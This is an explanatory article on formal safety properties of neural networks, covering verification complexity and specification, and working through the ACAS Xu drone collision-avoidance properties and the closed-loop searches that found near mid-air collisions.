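# Formal safety properties for neural networks in autonomous driving, drones and face authentication

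## What is a formal safety property of a neural network?

A formal safety property of a neural network is a mathematical statement that, for every input of a given kind, the output stays within given limits. The statement is either true or false of a particular network, and a program can often find out which. Testing cannot show that it is true, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both trainable networks and proofs of program correctness to Alan Turing, who described trainable "unorganized machines" in 1948 and a year later proved that a small routine computes factorials. Research on the two remained largely separate until the 2010s.

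### The network as a function

Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a network is an ordinary function f. It takes a list of numbers x (pixel brightnesses, say, or speeds and angles) and returns another list, f(x). Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual one in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

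ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU outputs a positive sum unchanged (it is "on") and replaces a negative sum with zero (it is "off"). These units make the network linear in pieces, and the number of pieces can be enormous. Without them, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two tiny networks with the same layout of two inputs and three ReLUs. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its inputs exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to approximate the maximum, but nobody can tell from its weights how it behaves on other inputs. Trained networks resemble the second one but have far more weights.

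The properties one can require of a network depend on its job. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) describes several jobs. In an automatic braking system, the network only does perception, finding objects in the camera image, while a conventional controller works the brakes. In end-to-end control, the network computes steering commands directly from sensor data. A network that approves loans makes stand-alone decisions, and its output does not change its next input. Face authentication is mostly this last kind of job. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an example of control.

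### The general form

Nearly all the properties that verifiers check fit one template:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x))

The precondition P picks out the inputs that the property covers, and the postcondition Q must be true of the output for all of them. In Albarghouthi's example, a robot must never choose "right" while an obstacle stands to its right. If one input is the distance in metres that a sensor measures on that side, P can be "this distance is at most 0.5" and Q can be "the score for 'right' is not the highest". Both are inequalities between numbers, the form that most verifiers accept. If the input is a camera image instead, P would have to be a formula over pixels that is true exactly when the image shows an obstacle on the right, and nobody has such a formula.

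The template does not restrict the network's output for inputs outside the precondition P, so a property with a very narrow precondition can be true but almost useless.

### A worked example

Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

and let the property be y ≤ 1.

A fast method bounds each unit separately. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the upper bounds gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1, because the method ignores the fact that the two outputs are never both positive.

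Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 recovers that fact. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so this argument is a *proof* of the property.

The tighter property y ≤ 0.9 is false, because the input (1, 0) satisfies the precondition and gives y = 1. Such an input is called a *counterexample*, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Random testing could easily miss every violation, because only 1% of the input square gives y above 0.9. A hundred random tests would all pass about 37% of the time.

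The remaining outcome is a *time-out*. One split was enough here, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*, which introduced one of the first practical verifiers, that n ReLUs can force a solver through 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks they checked have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier that runs out of time has not shown whether the property holds, so a time-out earns no points in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150.

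Rounding makes the distinction between proof and counterexample slightly less sharp. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. The bound y ≤ 1 is tight at (1, 0), so with an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1.0001, 0) would have counted as a counterexample even though it lies outside the permitted square. The judges could then have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how a computer executes the network.

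### Why checking is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, but nobody knows of any. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies P and breaks Q is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found gaps in both halves of the proof. Their repairs make it clearer than the original proof why the problem is hard.

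In the first half, Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate. The bad input itself would be the more obvious choice, but it is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no argument that one can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a bad input with that pattern or shows that none exists. For y ≤ 0.9, the pattern "first unit on, second off" yields the bad input (1, 0). The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when their number is bounded.

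The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, one is given many clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes every clause true. A network can imitate a clause, since 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if any of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all are 0. But the inputs are continuous, so something must force each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The original construction let through values in between (Katz and colleagues later fixed that part themselves). Sälzer and Lange's replacement is the worked example above with x2 set to ½. Then y is the distance of x1 from ½, and y = ½ only if x1 is 0 or 1. Requiring y = ½ therefore restricts an input to two values, true and false, and n such inputs have 2ⁿ possible settings. The construction needs only one hidden layer.

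This result is about finding violations. Proving that a property holds means showing that no violation exists, a task that *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. Someone who receives a counterexample from a verifier can confirm it by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short check that would work for every true property. Real chips use rounded numbers, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that limited precision does not make the problem easier.

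All this describes the worst case. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues' solver never nested its splits anywhere near 300 deep. A *complete* verifier keeps splitting until it has an answer, which can take exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that an *incomplete* verifier saves time by stopping at easily computed bounds, such as y ≤ 2, but may fail to decide. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls networks of more than a few million neurons a challenge.

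### System, environment, specification

So far the property has concerned one pass through the network, which makes it an open-loop property. Vehicles need more. Seshia and colleagues describe verification as a procedure with three ingredients: the system S, a model E of its environment, and the specification Φ that S must satisfy when it operates in E. For automatic braking, S is the car with its camera, network and controller, and E contains the road, the other vehicles and the pedestrians. They write Φ as

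G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

where G means "always" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and Δ is the minimum safe distance.

Φ is attractive because it does not refer to pixels. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to specify a perception task that mimics human vision, whereas the requirement on the whole car fits on one line. The disadvantage is that E must now describe how the world behaves and what the camera captures of it. Φ also does not translate neatly into a requirement on the network. In earlier work, the same group derived constraints on the network's inputs from such a Φ, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification.

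For behaviour over time, there is also a distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, and any violation occurs at an identifiable moment, such as when a car comes within 20 centimetres of a cyclist. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as a drone returning to its base. No finite recording can refute it, because the drone might still come back. With a deadline, such as "returns within ten minutes", it becomes a safety property.

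In this technical sense, every property of the form "if P(x) then Q(x, f(x))" is a safety property, even a bound such as y ≤ 1 that has no bearing on anyone's physical safety. A parked car satisfies the braking specification, so a useful vehicle must also be required to make progress.

### One run or several

Some properties need more than one run before a violation becomes visible. Suppose a loan network must be monotone in income: if applicant A earns more than applicant B and is otherwise identical, then A must get the loan whenever B does. A's rejection looks fine by itself. Only B's approval next to it reveals the fault. Properties of this kind are *hyperproperties*, a term from computer security. Seshia and colleagues use the distinction as the second axis of their classification, after sorting properties by meaning:

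| Class | Example of what it requires | Runs needed to see a violation |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The car keeps its distance | One, except for some security policies |
| Input–output robustness | Small input changes leave the output alike | One around a fixed input, two if it must hold everywhere |
| Input–output relations | P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)) | One |
| Semantic invariance | Shifting a car within the image does not change the answer "car" | Two |
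| Monotonicity | Higher income never hurts an application | Two |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway decisions | Several, often with probabilities |
| Input assumptions | Inputs follow the distribution used in training | Many |
| Coverage criteria | The tests activate certain neurons | One or many |
| Temporal specifications | A network with memory behaves correctly over time | One sequence |
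| Learning algorithms | The training code is free of certain errors | One |

The people who proposed these classes acknowledge that they overlap, and the terminology is not yet settled. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "hyper-properties" for guarantees that cover any input, not only inputs near the data. Its examples compare runs of a network, as hyper-properties usually do, but its definition differs from the usual one.

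In theory, properties that compare two runs of a network are little harder to verify than properties of a single run. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places monotonicity in the same complexity class as a simple bound on one output. Changing the quantifiers makes the problem harder. A network has a backdoor if there is a trigger such that every image carrying it gets the wrong label, and for triggers built from a finite set of values, checking this is one complexity level higher. In practice, comparing two runs is also difficult, because the verifier places two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

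### "For all inputs" and "with probability at least p"

A weaker kind of property allows some failures. *BaB-prob* (2025) defines it for a random input with a known distribution, where the output must satisfy the specification with at least a chosen probability. In the worked example, y ≤ 0.9 holds with probability 0.99 if both inputs are uniformly random. The network therefore satisfies "y ≤ 0.9 with probability at least 0.95" but not "y ≤ 0.9 for all inputs".

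Sampling gives only a statistical answer to such a question, with some chance of error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead compute a range guaranteed to contain the true probability. Both approaches depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. If the real inputs cluster around (1, 0), the figure of 0.99 no longer holds, and an attacker who chooses the input will choose one near that point. A probability may therefore suit random sensor noise, but it is a weaker guarantee against someone trying to fool a face scanner.

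### The operational design domain

Every property must specify the conditions it covers. For vehicles, engineers call the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work the *operational design domain*. These can include types of road, weather, speeds or classes of airspace. In the worked example, the domain is the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The property y ≤ 1 was proved only for that square, and if the inputs can go up to 2, the same network violates it at (2, 0).

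A domain described in words has to be translated into a precondition P on the network's inputs. "Below 60 km/h" is an inequality on one input, but "daylight, no snow" has no such form when the input is an image. If P is too wide, it covers mostly noise, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless, and no sensible network could satisfy the property. If P is too narrow, the proof leaves out conditions that the vehicle will meet. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases the inputs a network will encounter have no precise definition. P is usually defined instead as a collection of small regions around the training examples, which assumes that the training data represent the domain.

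Seshia and colleagues suggest describing the scene instead of the pixels. The description s lists the cars, the pedestrians and the state of the road, and a rendering procedure R turns it into an image R(s). Preconditions on s are easy to write, but any proof depends on R producing what a real camera would have produced.

### Why a complete specification is out of reach

People train neural networks for tasks where they have examples but no rule. A complete specification of an animal classifier would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig remarks that if we could do that, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

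When a task has an exact rule, a network's weights can sometimes be written directly from it. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model did this for tasks including the Luhn checksum (the check digit on payment cards) and shortest paths, and certificates then established where the networks were correct. One shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but because the task was fully specified, its certificate could show that it goes wrong from distance 4,097.

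ACAS Xu is a partial exception among trained networks because a very large table of rules existed before the network did. Albarghouthi explains that the network is useful because it compresses this table into something much smaller. Camera and face networks have no such table, so engineers can specify only parts of what they want, and these parts do not fully define the task. For example, Albarghouthi writes that an image classifier's answer should not change when someone adjusts the image's brightness or contrast, rotates it or applies a photo filter. More such requirements could always be added. He counts himself among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

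## How were properties written for a drone's collision-avoidance network?

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and once a second advises the drone to keep its course or to turn. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published ten properties of an experimental neural-network version, and researchers have tested their verifiers on them ever since. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the properties themselves. Few networks have had properties written by people who knew the system better, yet one of the ten turned out to be wrong.

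### From a table to 45 networks

The original system uses a table of scores, not a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a step-by-step model in which each action leads, with some randomness, to a new situation. A computer then calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in the table. In flight, the system looks up the entry nearest to its current situation and picks the advisory with the best score.

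The table was too large. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full version takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping entries in areas where the values vary smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still need over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a system that would run on old ones, and they put the practical limit at about 120 MB.

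A network with about 600,000 weights needs only 2.4 MB. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased the figure to 90–94%.

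The single network was also 50 times slower than the table, too slow for old hardware that may have to handle 30 intruders at once. So they split it into 45 small networks, only one of which runs in any given situation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.45 against 1.47 per 10,000 encounters), but they reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. Katz and colleagues checked an early prototype of the set, in which each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and all 45 fit into less than 3 MB.

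### Inputs, advisories and scores

Every network receives the same five numbers:

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | Direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the drone's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | Drone's speed | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
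| v_int | Intruder's speed | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The ranges come from property 7, which covers every position, heading and speed. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so the intruder is on the left when θ is positive. The two aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ is 0 and in opposite directions when ψ is π or −π.

The network returns five scores, one for each advisory. Sheikhi and Bak, in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, list the advisories as "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second). The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the highest score is chosen, but all ten properties follow the lowest-score rule, so a "maximal" score in them is the worst one.

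Two more quantities, the previous advisory and τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation), determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and τ has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds. For example, network N2,9 runs when the previous advisory was weak left, the second value, and τ is 100 seconds, the ninth. Using separate networks made the properties a little easier to specify, since a condition like "the previous advisory was weak left" is met by choosing the right network and needs no inequality.

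### The ten properties and their results

The table below follows the appendix of the 2017 paper. Its last column shows the share of the five-dimensional input box that the precondition covers, calculated from the published ranges.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 | Share of input box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 2 in 10,000 |
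| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not score worst | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Anything but "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way more slowly | Anything but "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held | 6 in a billion |
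| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5 in 10,000 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | All of it |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held | 3 in 100 million |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 3 in 100,000 |

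The short descriptions hide how specific the preconditions are. Property 5 sounds like a general rule for intruders on the left, but its exact form is:

if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then "strong right" has the lowest score.

The intruder must be 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the drone's nose, and its heading must be within 0.3 degrees of opposite to the drone's. Katz and colleagues proved the property only for N1,1, the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 0.

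Counting each pair of a property and a network separately gives 171 cases, of which 130 held, 36 failed and 5 timed out. Later papers count differently. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties, while *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) has 186 cases because the organisers run properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those left out of the original tests. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports a verifier that settled all the original cases and a few new ones, 178 in total, without timing out.

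### Property 2: the specification was wrong

Property 2 in full is:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the highest of the five.

The property covers situations where the intruder is more than ten miles away and moving at no more than 66 km/h. "Clear of conflict" should be good advice in these situations, but the property requires only that the network not rank it last of the five options. A network could rank it fourth, advise a turn every time and still satisfy the property. Katz and colleagues tested the property on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and their verifier reported counterexamples for 35 of them.

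They then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 did not allow for this.

The bias was probably deliberate. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty in the score table that worsens the score for "clear of conflict" if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight courses. The penalty keeps the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision, and it applies at long distances too. Property 2 restricts distance and speed but neither of the two angles, so its precondition includes an intruder directly in the drone's path. At the speeds given, the drone would reach that intruder in 44 to 56 seconds (calculated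 from the published ranges). Ten miles is a short distance for an aircraft flying at over 1,250 km/h, and a drone in that position should arguably keep turning.

The number 35 is slightly too high because the 2017 verifier calculated with rounded numbers. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that a rounding bug made the verifier produce false counterexamples for two networks that satisfy the property. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) found 34 networks that violate the property. These corrections differ slightly, perhaps because the later paper did not test the same selection of networks, but nearly all of the networks violate the property by any of these counts. N3,3 satisfies it, according to exact calculations in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation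 Functions* (2023).

The repair paper uses property 2, which had become a benchmark, as a test case because so many networks violate it. Its method changes each of the 34 networks until the property holds. This is a reasonable way to test a repair method, but it would be odd as engineering, since the networks' designers had already said that the behaviour needed no repair.

### Property 8: the network was wrong

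Property 8 concerns N2,9, so the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation:

if −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

The intruder can be at any distance, behind the drone and to its right, flying almost parallel to it. With so much time left, the drone can either finish its gentle left turn or stop turning, and any other advice would be strange. The property permits "weak left", so it accounts for the bias towards repeating advice, which property 2 did not.

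After about 11 hours, the verifier found an input for which the network advised something else. Katz and colleagues found that the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already pointed to the same discrepancy, and the researchers announced that they would retrain the network.

For both property 2 and property 8, the verifier returned a list of five numbers that broke the property. The designers could not tell from this list, the network and the ten formulas alone whether the network or the property was wrong. They settled the question for property 2 from what they knew about the system's intended behaviour, and for property 8 from the table.

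### Property 3, worked from the published ranges

Property 3 comes closest to what most people would want from a collision-avoidance system: if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". It held on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They left out the three for which no alert is in progress and vertical separation will last at least another 60 seconds, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be correct there. The precondition is:

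1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

To see how much of the input box this covers, divide the width of each range by the full width of that input:

- distance: 300 / 60,760 ≈ 0.0049
- direction: 0.12 / 2π ≈ 0.019
- heading: (π − 3.10) / 2π ≈ 0.0066
- drone's speed: 220 / 1,100 = 0.2
- intruder's speed: 240 / 1,200 = 0.2

The product is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.5 parts in 100 million.

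This figure is a volume, which would equal the chance of meeting such a situation only if all combinations of the five inputs were equally common, and they are not. A small region near a collision can matter far more than a large one in which nothing happens. This region probably matters less than its volume suggests, because both aircraft must be flying faster than about 1,050 km/h, which is above an airliner's cruising speed, and few drones would ever be in that situation.

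The timing is awkward as well. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. In that time, even a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet to the side. The proof shows that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" in the last second before the aircraft meet. It does not cover the preceding half minute, when a turn could still make a real difference. (Whether a whole sequence of advisories avoids the collision is a matter for the closed loop.)

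The property also has a gap in the headings it covers. Two aircraft meet exactly head-on when ψ is π, which is the same heading as −π because angles wrap round. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers headings up to 2.4 degrees from head-on, but only on one side. It includes an intruder with ψ = 3.13 but excludes one with ψ = −3.13, although their headings differ by little more than one degree. The property therefore applies when the oncoming aircraft is angled slightly towards the drone's left, but not when it is angled slightly towards the right. The network receives ψ as a plain number, so these nearly identical headings lie at opposite ends of its input range, and its construction does not force it to treat them alike. This gap too follows from the published numbers. A second check with −π ≤ ψ ≤ −3.10 would close it and double the share of the input space covered to 5 parts in 100 million.

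Property 4 is even narrower because it requires ψ = 0 exactly, so it covers only a flat slice of the box, with no volume. A network's scores change continuously, so the advice probably stays the same for headings very close to 0, but the proof does not establish how close.

Each property that held on at least one network covers at most 0.05% of the box. Property 7, the only one that covers the whole box, timed out, and property 8, which covers the next largest share, failed. Five of the ten properties apply to N1,1, and together they restrict its output on less than 0.1% of its inputs.

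### Why these properties could be written at all

CAISAR is a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers. Its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* attributes the popularity of ACAS-Xu as a test case to its few inputs and their clear meaning. All five inputs are physical quantities, so "straight ahead" becomes a small range of θ, and "approaching" a small range of ψ.

Because the network has so few inputs, its behaviour can also be plotted. Katz and colleagues drew a map of a head-on encounter, seen from above, in which the colour of each point shows the advisory the drone would get if the intruder were there. The colours form large, tidy regions, but the map came from a finite number of samples, and there could be wrong advisories between them. Several of the ten properties look like boxes drawn on such a map, each required to have a single colour throughout. This would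 explain the very narrow ranges of ψ in properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, which are all close to head-on. Katz and colleagues also give three general aims: the system should not advise unnecessary turns, its alerting regions should be uniform, and strong alerts should not appear when τ is high.

Some of the boundaries were apparently chosen as round numbers on the network's input scale rather than taken from aviation. Converted to that scale with the ranges in CAISAR's tutorial, the distance of 55,947.691 feet in properties 1 and 2 is 0.6, and the two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45. There is probably no operational reason for "distant" to begin at that distance rather than a mile closer.

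The third advantage was the lookup table, an independent record of the right answers for millions of situations. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten properties on the five certified tables themselves, one for each previous advisory. They first turned each table into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that always leads to the same advisory as the table.

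Property 8 holds on the table for "weak left", which supports the original judgement that the network was at fault. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five tables, while 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail on at least two. Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the system the networks imitate, and ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth.

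Their results are less damaging than this suggests. Katz and colleagues stated properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and both hold on that table. The failures appear when the properties are extended to other previous advisories, where the bias towards repetition may again play a part. The comparison is loose for properties 1 and 2, because they are about scores and the diagrams store only the chosen advisory. Boniol and colleagues must have checked some reworded version of them. Still, a requirement that is sensible for one previous advisory can be wrong for another.

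Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. Where the table advises "clear of conflict", the networks agree in 92–99% of situations, but where it advises a turn, they agree in only 57–70%. That is much worse than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their single large network. Differences between the tables may explain part of the gap. The certified tables have nearly 90 million situations for each previous advisory, compared with about 24 million in the version that Julian and colleagues compressed, so the networks were probably trained on an older table than the one Boniol and colleagues used.

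When the table and the network disagree, the table is sometimes wrong. It treats every situation like the nearest one it has stored, whereas a network's scores change smoothly between stored situations. In one encounter that Julian and colleagues simulated, the network turned the drone in the opposite direction to the one the table chose and avoided a near mid-air collision.

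## Do properties of the network make the aircraft safe?

The properties proved for the ACAS Xu networks do not make the aircraft safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated a drone steered by the 45 networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties. They found near mid-air collisions within about a minute of computing time.

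Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. A collision takes a minute or more to develop, and each advisory changes the situation for which the network computes the next one. A network can therefore give the right advisory in every checked case and still lead the drone into a collision.

### The closed-loop property

A closed loop is the network together with the vehicle it steers. Its properties usually concern the vehicle's state (where it is, how fast it moves) and not the network's output, as Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. The basic safety property is:

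for every path s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ, if s₁ is an allowed starting state, then none of the states is unsafe

In a path, the laws of motion and the network's advisory in each state determine the next state. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran consider all paths that start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range, at any headings and speeds the networks were built for. The unsafe states are *near mid-air collisions*, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, is zero.

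The property also needs a model of the physics, and Bak and Tran chose favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed and carries out every advisory immediately, at exactly the right turn rate. The sensors make no errors, and the check for collisions happens only once a second, so it could miss a very brief one. Real conditions are less favourable, but a system ought at least to be safe under these. Any collision is also stronger evidence against the system, because sensor noise or a slow pilot can't have caused it.

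### Searching backwards from the collision

The allowed starting states are so varied that following all of them forwards is expensive. Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards:

1. They place the intruder at the origin, flying east, since only relative positions matter. Then they divide all possible collisions into boxes 500 feet wide, with speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. Counting the five possible last advisories, and whether or not the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, this makes 1,267,200 boxes.
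2. For each box, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, say, "weak right". This step is exact, because the motion between two advisories is linear and can run in reverse.
3. They check whether the network really would have advised "weak right" there, and discard the states where it would not.
4. They repeat this until no states remain, in which case the collision cannot happen, or until the trail leads back beyond 60,760 feet, in which case it can.

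The third step would normally need a verifier. Bak and Tran avoid this by slightly changing the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, and running the network once per cell is enough to find it, whatever the network's size or type.

The drawback of rounding is that a safety proof covers only the rounded system. One can check a collision found in that system by replaying its starting state on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the search continues on a finer grid. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision in the original one.

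### Four collisions

Using the coarsest grid, the search found collisions in under a minute, and these also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran published four cases in full, two from this search and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The last column below is calculated from the starting states of these cases.

| Case | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Distance with the advisories (ft) | Distance if neither aircraft had turned (ft) |
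|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | 493 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,260 |
| Fast drone | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | about 56,000 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | under 500 | 75 |

In the late turn, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. The aircraft were already on course for a near mid-air collision, which the network failed to prevent but did not cause.

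The tail chase is worse. The intruder comes from behind and to the left. If the drone did nothing, the intruder would cross well behind it and then pass it on the right, and the two would stay more than 4,000 feet apart. But when they are about ten miles apart, the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for nearly all of the next 54 seconds. The drone turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

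The slow intruder case has the most ordinary speeds, about 120 km/h for the drone and 430 km/h for the other aircraft. The network advises left turns until the intruder is directly behind the drone, 142 seconds into the encounter. At that point θ, the direction to the intruder, jumps from −π to π, and the advice jumps from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. None of the ten properties requires the network to give similar advice on both sides of such a jump.

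These networks were trained on an early prototype of the system, so the four cases do not show that the certified tables have the same faults.

### A proof, but only for very fast drones

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in that range for every intruder speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

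This is a closed-loop proof over a range of speeds, which is rare. But the range starts at 1,000 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner cruises. The next range down, 950 to 1,000, contains the fast-drone collision in the table, at 964.1 feet per second. That collision is marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when vertical separation runs out and the limit is 500. The long right turn that led to it is a more serious fault, because the aircraft would have been over ten miles apart at that moment if neither had turned.

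One could also make the rounding permanent, so that the proof applies to the system that actually flies. Bak and Tran think this might appeal to certifiers. A rounded network behaves like a large lookup table but takes only as much storage as the network.

Random simulation missed some kinds of collision that the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and another 100 batches with the altitudes converging. The equal-altitude batches contained 17 collisions on average. The converging batches averaged 0.07, so a single batch would most likely have contained none. In every random collision, the drone flew at 452 feet per second or slower and the intruder at 928 or faster. The backward search found collisions with drones at 882 and 964, and with an intruder at 390.

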